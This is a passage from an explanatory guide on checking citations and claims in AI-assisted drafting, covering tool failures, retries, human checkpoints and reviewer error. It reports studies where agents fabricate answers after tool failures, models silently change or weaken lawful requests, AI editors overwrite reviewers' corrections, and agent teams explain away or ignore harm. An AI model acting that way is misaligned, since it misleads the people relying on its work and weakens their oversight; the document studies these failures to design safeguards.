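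Finally, the formula treats references as independent, but false ones cluster. In the *Lancet* audit, about 0.004% of references were fabricated, but papers with any fabricated references had 1.44 on average. Each paper had roughly 39 checked references, so a reviewer who finds one fabrication should expect about 1% of the paper's other references to be false too, more than two hundred times the usual rate. One confirmed fabrication is therefore a good reason to recheck the whole list.

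### What AI agents do when retrieval fails

An agent that drafts documents will eventually ask for a source and not get it. Researchers have tested similar situations by deliberately breaking agents' tools. Those agents were looking up bank balances or sales totals, so the exact rates may not apply to citations.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. Under the main prompt, the model always admitted that it had no answer when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned a blanked-out value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest, meaning that the model invented a value, passed on the useless one as if it were real, or gave a false reason for declining. Across all eight kinds of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

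In a second experiment, reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks using real files and databases. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of the 2,100 runs with a deliberate fault ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when the tool returned only part of the data. One agent received half the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In a further test, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data and in 16.0% after a plain refusal.

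Sethi and colleagues found cut-off responses the least dangerous of the failures that the tool did not report, with a dishonest rate of 3.5%. This seems to conflict with the other experiment's finding on incomplete data. But the cut-off responses ended before the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing, whereas half a table can look complete. In a drafting workflow, the nearest equivalent to half a table is an abstract or the first few pages of a report, from which a model could easily write as if it had read the rest.

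Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often after repeated failures. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. Most of the fabricating agents apparently never detected a problem. But even when the operating system explicitly denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in an invented answer.

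Web requests often fail while appearing to succeed. A web server answers each request with a status code, and 200 means the request succeeded. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) downloaded thousands of pages in October 2026 and found that 20.9% of those that arrived with a 200 lacked the page's main content. They contained a test for robots, an error message, an empty frame that needed a browser to fill it, or some other page. The pages were labeled automatically, and a reviewed sample suggests that the figure is probably somewhat high, but even a rate of 15% would give an agent many chances to write from a page it never received.

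Both lines of work imply that silent failures should be reported before the model sees them. Zhang recommends that the tool that fetches pages label every response with what it got, such as "content", "blocked" or "substitute page". Three simple tests together caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. They check whether the page has fewer than 930 characters of text, whether the request ended up at the site's homepage, and whether the page resembles what the site returns for a made-up address.

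Instructions to the model can also help if they give it an alternative to answering. Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard prompts in nine widely used agent frameworks included instructions for when a tool fails. When they required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before each answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A program can halt the workflow when it finds the word FAILED. It should also halt when the line is missing, because nearly half of the responses without it contained a fabrication. The main test used a single model, now well out of date, but the instruction also helped when used with the prompts of three of the frameworks.

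A general instruction to be honest had less effect. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, and fabrication fell only from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not fall at all when the agents received partial data, presumably because an agent that treats part of a document as the whole will not report anything missing. For that case, the fetching tool would need to record how much it received, such as 2 of 40 pages.

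### When a source is unreachable

If a check cannot finish, the workflow can block the claim (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). An unfinished check provides no new information about the citation, so p stays at the base rate. With p at 2% and a cost of $10, failing closed is the better choice under the formula whenever L exceeds $500.

The argument for failing open is that sources are often unreachable. Zhang tried to download the web pages behind 6,156 claims from a 2023 collection in which experts had judged that the sources at least partly supported the claims. A plain download produced a usable page for only 40.5% of them. The link was dead for 11.0%, the download failed in some other way for 36.4%, often because the site blocked the request, and 12.2% returned a 200 status without usable content. The links were three years old, so those in a fresh draft should fail less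 often, but a workflow that halted at every failed download would still often halt over good sources.

Most of these halts are avoidable. A browser that runs a page's scripts received a success response (HTTP 200) for 43.5% of the pages that had blocked the plain download, though some of those responses still had no usable content. The browser takes about 20 seconds per page, compared with under 2 for a plain download. Zhang calculated that using it only for the pages that the simple tests flagged would yield as much usable content as using it for every page, and would take an average of 5.8 seconds per page. If the browser fails, the next option is a web archive, and then a colleague with a library subscription, who can often open a paywalled article within a minute.

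For the rest, a good compromise is to fail open during drafting and closed at release. Work on other passages can then continue, which keeps c low, and nothing is released unchecked. Gallant Lab's toolkit works roughly like this. Its final step does not produce the finished spreadsheet if any reference fails the audit, but the user can ask for a copy marked as a draft.

Both policies depend on distinguishing "source unreachable" from "not found". *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for lecturers who mark dissertations, recommends flagging a reference at once if its link is dead. On Zhang's collection, this rule would have flagged about one in nine claims whose source had certainly existed. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of chatbots' orthodontic advice, is more careful. Its automatic check counts a citation as "not assessed"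 if the request failed. In a manual follow-up, the researchers recorded an identifier as absent only when two separate services gave a definite "not found".

A checker that treats every page returned with HTTP status 200 as the source makes the opposite kind of error and compares the claim with the wrong text. When Zhang counted all such pages as sources, 21.9% of the sources that had supported a claim in 2023 no longer appeared to support it. Excluding the unusable pages reduced the share to 5.8%. In a claim record, most of that difference would appear as sound claims marked "not found" or even "contradicted".

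### How often to retry

Repeating a failed request makes sense only if the fault may clear. Kaynar and colleagues tested a second AI model that supervised the agent, and gave it different advice for different faults. After a timeout or a busy-server error, the agent should retry once or twice, then try another route or report the failure. If the source requires a login or permission, it should not retry. If the data arrive damaged or incomplete, it should retry once, then treat them as unavailable.

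A limit of two or three retries is reasonable for temporary faults. In the researchers' test environment, each retry succeeded half the time, so two retries would clear 75% of such faults and three would clear 87.5%. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries up to three times, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

Some access limits last too long for retries to help. Gallant Lab notes that OpenAlex, a large scholarly database, allows users without an access key 1,000 credits a day, and each title search uses 10. A checker without a key would run out after 100 titles, and every later reference would look unreachable until midnight UTC. The toolkit therefore checks its access to the databases before it starts. If access is too limited, it stops and asks the user whether to get a key, do a smaller search or wait.

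### How much to halt

A halt can cover one claim, a section or the whole document. Halting a single claim disrupts the least work and suits a detail the document could omit. If other statements depend on the claim, the halt should cover them too. For example, the council's briefing might use the breakfast trial to estimate future exam results. Polishing that section makes little sense while nobody knows whether the trial measured exam results.

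Publishers face a similar choice when they find false references in a published article. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, suggests correcting the article if one or two false references are incidental to the main findings, and retracting it if they are central to the conclusions. The same test works before release, when acting on the result takes far less effort.

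The whole document should be held back from release if even one claim is unresolved. It should also stop when a fabrication is confirmed, because the clustering described above makes every other reference more suspect. An unreachable source alone does not justify stopping the whole document.

### Replacing, rewriting or deleting the claim

When a source turns out to be missing, the workflow should forbid asking the model for a replacement. The model will probably offer a real paper on the right subject, which will pass every check for existence but may have nothing to do with the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes an example of such a ban in its prompt, which allows the agent to open only web pages that its own searches have returned and forbids it to guess an address or invent a source's identifier.

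Making the substitution impossible is safer than forbidding it in a prompt. In Gallant Lab's toolkit, a program rather than the agent writes each reference. It rebuilds the reference from the record behind its verified DOI and rejects any row not marked to show that its current identifiers passed the check. People can still replace a source for good reasons, but the new source enters the claim record as a new row and goes through every check.

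Otherwise, somebody has to change the text or pass the decision on. Deleting the claim is quick and suits incidental details, as long as nothing else depends on it. Deleting only the citation is worse than doing nothing, because the unsupported statement stays and the sign of a problem is gone. Rewriting works when the source is sound but the draft overstates what it found. In the briefing, the official could replace the sentence on exam results with what the trial found about attendance. The new sentence then needs its own check.

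Escalation, or referring the claim to someone with more knowledge or authority, takes the most time and effort. It is right when the document's main argument depends on the claim, or when the person who supplied the claim may know where it came from. If the council wants to fund breakfasts because of exam results, neither the drafting model nor a junior official should quietly change the argument to one about attendance.

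A mistaken halt should be easy to undo, whatever the remedy. Kaynar and colleagues first had their supervising model judge whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then replaced most of this judgement with a program that checked whether the answer's figures appeared in the tools' output, and gave the agent one chance to revise after a rejection. These changes and the supervision during the task together cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The combination helped least with partial data, where the wrong total does follow from the rows the agent received.

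### Waiting for a person

When the workflow halts for a person's decision, that person may not reply for hours. The software has to save the draft and the claim record, wait, and resume where it stopped. Two open-source systems do this in different ways.

Apache Airflow schedules data-processing jobs and can run AI agents as part of them. Its *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators* describes a review loop in which the agent produces a draft and the task checks every ten seconds for a person's response. The reviewer can approve the draft, reject it or ask for changes. Drafts and comments go into XCom, Airflow's store for passing data between tasks. By default the reviewer sees at most five versions and has to approve or reject the fifth. The task occupies a worker slot throughout the review, so a few drafts left overnight could hold up other jobs.

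Eino, a framework for building AI agents, can save an agent's work and shut down while a reviewer decides. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, an agent that needs a decision triggers an interrupt. Eino then saves the agent's state to a CheckPointStore under a CheckPointID and marks the exact place where the agent stopped with an InterruptID. When the reviewer answers, the application calls ResumeWithParams with both identifiers and the decision, and the agent continues. It may resume on another machine, but only if the store is a shared database. The documentation's example keeps the state in memory, so a restart would erase it.

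Several claims may be awaiting review at once. If the reviewer answers only one, Eino requires the others to interrupt again to keep their saved state. The developer has to write this step, and forgetting it could let an unanswered claim through.

An organisation also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. GenAgent's *Checkpointer*, a guide to building review steps into AI agents, mentions automatic approval at a deadline as one option. This defeats the purpose of a stop condition, because a reviewer's silence doesn't make the citation any more likely to be sound, and silence is most likely when people are busy or away. In Airflow, a timeout raises an error, as does a request for changes to the last permitted version, and neither counts as approval. If the developer sets no time limit, the task waits indefinitely. The best use of a deadline is to pass the question to another person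 while the claim stays halted.

In outline, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
check(claim):
    result = look_up(claim.source)
    retry up to 2 times while result is a temporary fault
    claim.status = verified, contradicted, not_found or unreachable
    if p(claim.status) * claim.L > claim.c:
        save(draft, claim_record, claim.id)
        ask(reviewer, claim.id)
        halt(claim)

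on_decision(id, decision, reviewer):
    load(draft, claim_record, id)
    log(id, decision, reviewer)
    if decision is "confirmed":   mark as verified and continue
    if decision is "rewritten" or "new source":   check(new claim)
    if decision is "deleted":     remove the claim and continue

on_deadline(id):
    ask(next_reviewer, id)        # the claim stays halted

release(document):
    if any claim is halted or unreachable: refuse
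    if the text has changed since its last check: refuse
```

The function p gives the probability that a claim with a given status is false. The organisation can estimate this from its own tests of the checker. The last line guards against edits after approval, like those of the Texas lawyer who pasted a finished draft into ChatGPT.

### The Ars Technica quotations

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer. Shambaugh had rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. The article attributed quotations to his blog that he had never written. One of them, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, included the words "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".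 Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its *Editor’s Note* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of our standards".

Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces a statement from Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's new blog post to an existing draft. He tried to extract word-for-word passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. He said the tool's content policy kept it from processing the post because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He mistook the paraphrases for quotations and put them in the article without checking them against the blog. He added that his co-author had trusted him to supply accurate quotes.

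Some other accounts give a different reason for the first tool's failure. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026) attributes it to code on Shambaugh's site that blocked the tool. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI systems from collecting its text, had similarly guessed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that ChatGPT made up plausible quotations because it could not open the page. Edwards's account is the only first-hand one. If it is accurate, ChatGPT had the full text, so the problem was not retrieval.

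A rule to halt whenever a quotation does not appear word for word in the source would have stopped the error on either account. The post was only a couple of pages long, so a text search would have taken seconds. The search has to use the original post, not ChatGPT's version of it. An automatic checker might well have run into the same block that Shambaugh describes and returned "source unreachable". A workflow that fails open would then have published the quotations anyway, while one that fails closed would have held them until somebody opened the blog in an ordinary browser or gave the checker a copy of the text, which Edwards already had. Skipping this check led to a retraction, a public apology and, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports, the loss of Edwards's job.

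A rule that treats any tool's refusal as a halt might also have worked, by sending him back to copy the passages by hand. But it would be too broad, since a second tool can often do properly what the first one declined to do. Ars Technica's *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026), published in April, goes further. According to zdw's summary, *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, it bars staff from using AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, which would have ruled out both tools. But the site already had a written AI policy in February, and Edwards, ill and in a hurry, broke it without meaning to. A text search before publication would not have depended on his remembering the rule.

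## Where to place human checkpoints

The people who can judge whether a trial supports a claim, or whether a briefing answers its readers' question, usually have little time, and where they spend it determines which errors they can see.

### Four places in the workflow

In the council's briefing on school breakfasts, a reviewer could check the list of studies before anyone uses them, the claim record after the software pulls out the relevant passages, the finished draft, or the final version just before the council releases it.

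| Checkpoint | Errors a reviewer can see | Cost of finding them later | What can go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After source selection | Weak, outdated or irrelevant sources, and gaps in the list | Everything built on the source needs redoing | The model misreads a good source |
| After evidence extraction | Passages that do not support the planned statement or have lost their context | The draft's argument may depend on them | The model drops a caveat or attaches the wrong citation while writing |
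| After drafting | Overstated findings, missing citations, departures from the request | Colleagues have already edited text that somebody must now rewrite | Edits change sentences that a reviewer has checked |
| Before release | Damage from editing, claims still unresolved | A public correction, perhaps after readers have acted on the error | Only readers can catch what remains |

Errors are harder to correct the later they are found, as with the trial that measured attendance instead of exam results. A reviewer who opens the trial during source selection can take a minute to note what it measured. If no one notices until after drafting, the official has to rewrite the section and redo the forecast of exam results. If no one notices until after release, councillors may already have voted for the money.

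Early errors also spread. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) divides the work of AI research agents into three equal stages. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors arose in the first stage. Hirsch and colleagues found that most errors in one system's reports arose in the last agent, but they counted all errors, not only those that spread. An early checkpoint therefore stops errors that would lead to others, but not the many that enter during writing.

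The drafting model should receive the same extracts that the reviewer approved, so that the approval covers the material used in the draft. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an intermediate agent merges the extracts into notes, so approval of the extracts would not cover the notes. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the last agent the extracts themselves, the share of statements supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their statement rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test used only 50 research questions.

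Drafting can introduce errors that have nothing to do with sources. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 current models on 145 lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms that two parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently changed or weakened the request in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. A reviewer who compares the draft only with its sources will miss such changes, so the reviewer at the checkpoint after drafting also needs the original request.

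### Two experiments with checkpoints

Few researchers have measured the effect of a checkpoint in the middle of a workflow. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had a model rewrite fictional CVs to suit job advertisements. In one version of the workflow, Takano corrected each of 60 rewritten CVs against a list of the candidate's real claims before the next stage used it. An AI judge then counted the unsupported statements.

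| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements per CV | 6.88 | 2.82 |
| CVs with at least one | 96.7% | 75.0% |
| Invented names and contact details | 6 | 0 |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 |
| Plausible new claims | 244 | 111 |

The review caught every blatant invention but only about 55% of the subtler errors in the last two rows. Each advertisement also contained a requirement that the candidate did not meet. The model's CVs falsely claimed that the candidate met it 47% of the time, compared with 2% for the reviewed CVs. The difference is probably because the last question on Takano's checklist was about such claims.

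Simply instructing the model not to add unsupported facts led to fewer unsupported statements in total, with an average of 0.92 per CV and at least one in half the CVs. The instruction takes almost no effort, so a workflow should include it to leave the reviewer fewer errors to find, though Takano did not test it together with human review. The results come from one reviewer, who also ran the study, and would probably differ for other reviewers.

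Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow in which AI agents write economics papers. A researcher had to approve the question, then the method, then publication. Fixed programs also processed the data, replacing code that the agents would otherwise have written. Critical failures occurred in 16% of 100 runs with these safeguards and 72% of 100 runs without them. Fabricated references or evidence were the main problem in 3 runs with the safeguards and 21 without.

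It is less clear how much of this the human checkpoints achieved. In a smaller experiment with 20 runs per version, failures fell from 7 to 4 when checkpoints were added to the version with the fixed programs, and from 14 to 9 when they were added to the version without them. Differences of three and five runs could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also counted a refusal to publish as a success. That is reasonable, since the purpose of a checkpoint is to stop bad work, but it means a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a failure rate of zero.

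Their design still has one feature worth copying. The researcher approved the question and method before seeing any results, so an attractive result could not influence that approval. Likewise, an official who approves the studies on school breakfasts before reading the draft cannot favour those that support the draft's conclusion.

### The ISPOR study

The most direct comparison of checkpoint placements comes from health technology assessment, which health systems use to decide whether a treatment is worth paying for. *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?* (Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues), presented at the ISPOR Europe conference in Vienna in November 2026, examined 100 intermediate outputs from an AI-assisted workflow on cancer drugs. Experts judged 40 of the outputs wrong, including 14 with errors serious enough to count as "material". The researchers then calculated how many errors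 would remain under four arrangements of human checkpoints.

| Arrangement | Errors surviving | Material errors surviving |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 40 | 14 |
| Final review only | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint review, after evidence extraction | 14 | 0 |
| Staged review at each critical step | 0 | 0 |

These numbers don't measure how well people review. Dhaundiyal and colleagues assumed in advance which checkpoint would catch which type of error, then counted the errors that each arrangement would catch on that assumption. The zero for staged review follows from assigning every error to some checkpoint and assuming that the reviewer there would always succeed. All six authors work for Evalueserve, a services company that may have a commercial interest in the result.

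If reviewers caught 60% of the errors assigned to their checkpoint, rather than all of them, and had one chance to catch each error, about 30 errors would survive final review, 24 would survive midpoint review and 16 would survive staged review. Staged review still leaves the fewest errors, but that result is almost guaranteed because the assumptions give it more errors to catch.

The study is more useful as a guide to where experts think errors are visible. Under the researchers' assumptions, a final reviewer would catch 13 of the 14 material errors but only 3 of the 26 lesser ones, while a midpoint reviewer would catch all 14 and 12 of the 26. If these figures are roughly right, an organisation that can run only one checkpoint and cares mainly about serious errors loses little by putting it at the end, apart from the extra rewriting. But the experts' assessments leave out errors introduced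 after the midpoint, which are a strong reason not to rely on a midpoint review alone.

### What a second review adds

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and the first reviewer catches 60. If a second reviewer independently catches 60% of the remaining 40, 16 are left. But if the second reviewer leans on the first, perhaps by skimming whatever a colleague has already approved, and catches only 20% of the 40, then 32 are left. In general, the share of errors remaining is

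(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

where r₁ is the share that the first reviewer catches and r₂ is the share that the second catches of what the first missed. At 20% each, it would take four further reviews to do the work of one independent one.

An organisation can easily protect the independence of two reviewers by hiding the first reviewer's comments until the second has finished. It can also have one reviewer check statements against sources and the other check the draft against the request. Neither measure makes their errors fully independent, because some errors are hard for anyone to see.

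When two checkpoints are at different stages, errors that enter after the first are reviewed only once. If half the errors enter after the first checkpoint, and two independent reviewers each catch 60% of the errors they see, 16% of the early errors and 40% of the late ones would remain, or 28% overall. Moving both reviewers to the end would lower the overall figure to 16%, but early errors would by then have spread and would take longer to fix.

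For most documents with room for two human checkpoints, the best places are probably after evidence extraction and before release. At the first, the claim record shows each statement next to its source passage, which makes unsupported claims relatively easy to see. The final review covers changes made during drafting and editing. A long report on an unfamiliar subject may also need a check of the source list, because later reviewers are unlikely to notice a missing study.

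### Why edits must reopen verification

As the case of the Texas lawyer suggests, an edit meant to change only the style can invalidate an earlier check. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that turns "roughly 1.5 percent water" into "exactly 1.5 percent". A measurement of 1.49 percent fits the original wording but not the new one. The citation is unchanged, so a program that rechecks only the references would find nothing wrong.

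Long series of edits do more damage. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make a substantial change to a document and then, in a fresh session, to reverse it. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original. The researchers repeated this with different changes and scored how much of the content survived, using real documents from 52 fields. These are the scores for the best three models:

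| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

Even these three models lost about a quarter of the content on average after 20 edits, and all 19 models together lost an average of half. The losses came mostly from occasional severe errors, which are hard to spot in an otherwise tidy document. Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code worsened their results by an average of 6 points, although the set-up was basic.

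These figures overstate the risk to an ordinary briefing in late 2026, because newer models have replaced all three and reorganising a set of accounts is far more demanding than polishing a paragraph. Each field also had its own scoring formula, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences were wrong. But the experiment shows that errors accumulate over repeated edits, and that good results after two edits are weak evidence of good results after twenty. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%) but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

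An AI editor can also erase a reviewer's correction. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that reads a file before a co-author revises another section. The agent then saves the whole file from its earlier copy, which erases the co-author's revision. In the council's case, the official could correct "exam results" to "attendance" and find the old wording in the released version. The software can prevent this by blocking any save based on an outdated copy.

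The claim record can store the exact wording of each statement and the identifier of its source, so that a program can reset the row to unverified when either changes. Gallant Lab's toolkit ties each verification to a reference's current identifiers and runs any paper added late through the same checks. *CoWriter* (2026), a writing tool, detects edits that should be reviewed again, such as a pasted block of 500 characters or more, a deleted section that other passages still mention, or a new paragraph without a source.

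Even a small edit can change a claim, as when "may" becomes "will" or £1.40 becomes £140. It is therefore safer to exempt only formatting from review and recheck any changed wording, which takes seconds when the change is trivial. The reviewer should see the changes in context, because an edit can alter the meaning of a neighbouring claim. For example, if somebody deletes the sentence saying that the breakfast trial covered only rural schools, the next sentence may become misleading even though its wording hasn't changed. The final checkpoint therefore works best on a text that won't be edited again unless it goes back to the reviewer.

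### Waiting for approval and the power to interrupt

A person with the power to interrupt can stop or correct the work at any moment, but the work continues if they do nothing. A checkpoint holds the draft until someone reviews it, which matters most when the reviewer is busy or asleep.

Interruption lets a person catch problems between checkpoints and respond to ones that nobody foresaw. *AURA* (2026) describes a system for improving recommendation software in which engineers can read the evidence, comment or overrule the AI at every stage. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) includes an unusually detailed log of human interventions in 324 runs of an AI research workflow with gates between its stages. The researchers discarded some of the output in 35 runs. In two cases they caught incomplete work that a gate had passed, and in two others their own message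 had caused the problem, because the agents replied to it instead of running the analysis. A stage was stopped and restarted in 91 runs, but in at least 73 of them the cause was a usage limit, a crash or something similar, not concern about quality.

Organisations differ in how much explicit approval they build in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows on the automation platform n8n, found that most connected the model's output to an action without an explicit human step.

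A drafting workflow needs a human checkpoint before release, because a reviewer may not be watching at the right moment. Letting reviewers interrupt long stretches of searching and drafting also helps, provided they can see what the agents are doing.

### Which checkpoints a second AI model can hold

A second model can read every passage in a long claim record without getting tired, so organisations have good reason to use one as a reviewer. The problem is that models often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims that two models both accept as

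p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent and up to 5% when the errors overlap completely. The researchers tested 15 openly available models and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their answers. At that level, the two models in the example would both accept 2.1% of false claims, about four times the independent figure.

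The accuracy of the checking model matters more than which company built it, and choosing one from another company helps little. When the researchers used one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

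Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, which is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On the main set of questions, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed on the main set, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

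*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tended to be more strongly correlated.

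Disagreement between models is therefore more useful than agreement. A second model should have the power to halt a claim but not to release one that matters. On that basis, it can do much of the work at three of the checkpoints:

- After source selection, it can sort sources by relevance, which models judge better than support, and suggest missing ones for a person to consider.
- After evidence extraction, it can compare every statement with its passage and send the doubtful ones to a person, who also reads the sources for the main claims whatever the model thinks.
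- After drafting, it can list every difference between the draft and the request, or between the draft and the claim record.

A person should do the final check before release. Any error left by then has already got past at least one model, so a second model is more likely than usual to miss it too. Sign-off also requires someone who can take responsibility.

The reviewing model should work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the draft. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this approach, with the reviewer receiving only the finished text and a standard set of questions. This prevents the drafting model's explanations from influencing the review, but the reviewer also needs the cited sources to check whether they support the draft.

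### AI teams that check less

Many drafting systems now divide the work among several agents, which may check less carefully than a single agent would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single Claude models with teams of them on the same tasks. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

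When a manager agent and eight programmer agents all ran on Claude Mythos Preview, their programs caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So how a model behaves when working alone is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

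In the records of the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they did see harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it may explain the gap. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the average gap across the five models shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

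The researchers had agents review one another's work, gave each programmer a dedicated reviewer, and had the manager review everything. None of these obvious remedies consistently closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one agent as safety lead, responsible for meeting them and allowed to change any other agent's work. Together, these measures raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points across the five models, compared with the ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and the document alone added 15. The document did not make agents test more often, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions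 more cautious.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of agents write consulting proposals, which is closer to ordinary document drafting. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics scores, as judged by another model, above those of a single agent. Combining the lead with a safety document again worked best. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller with other models.

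The study covered only Claude models and did not test citations, but its remedy is easy to adapt. One agent should be responsible for every source, including those that another agent supplied, and should have permission to correct any section. The workflow should also give all the agents a written standard for what counts as support. In the council's briefing, the agent that finds the breakfast trial and the agent that writes about exam results could both follow their instructions, and no agent would be responsible for noticing the mismatch unless one had to compare the two.

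## Why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

Most drafting workflows rely on a human reviewer to catch what the software misses. In experiments, though, reviewers who know the subject well often approve drafts with serious errors. There are several explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and clinicians then edit and send the replies. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 such drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a typo in a medicine's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and mistaking a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a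 life-threatening complication of diabetes) for a stomach bug.

When 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors, 13 to 15 of them failed to correct each error, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

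The participants came from a single hospital system, and four errors are too few to show which kinds of error physicians miss most. Everyone worked from AI drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made writing from scratch.

Other tests have found higher detection rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in the assessments. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several medical studies.

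| Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Errors in AI-drafted messages | 25–35% |
| Experts on teaching videos | Errors planted in AI assessments | 44% |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Missing information | 50% |
| 12 radiologists | Missing words that a reader could spot from the text alone | 62% on average, from 42% to 92% |

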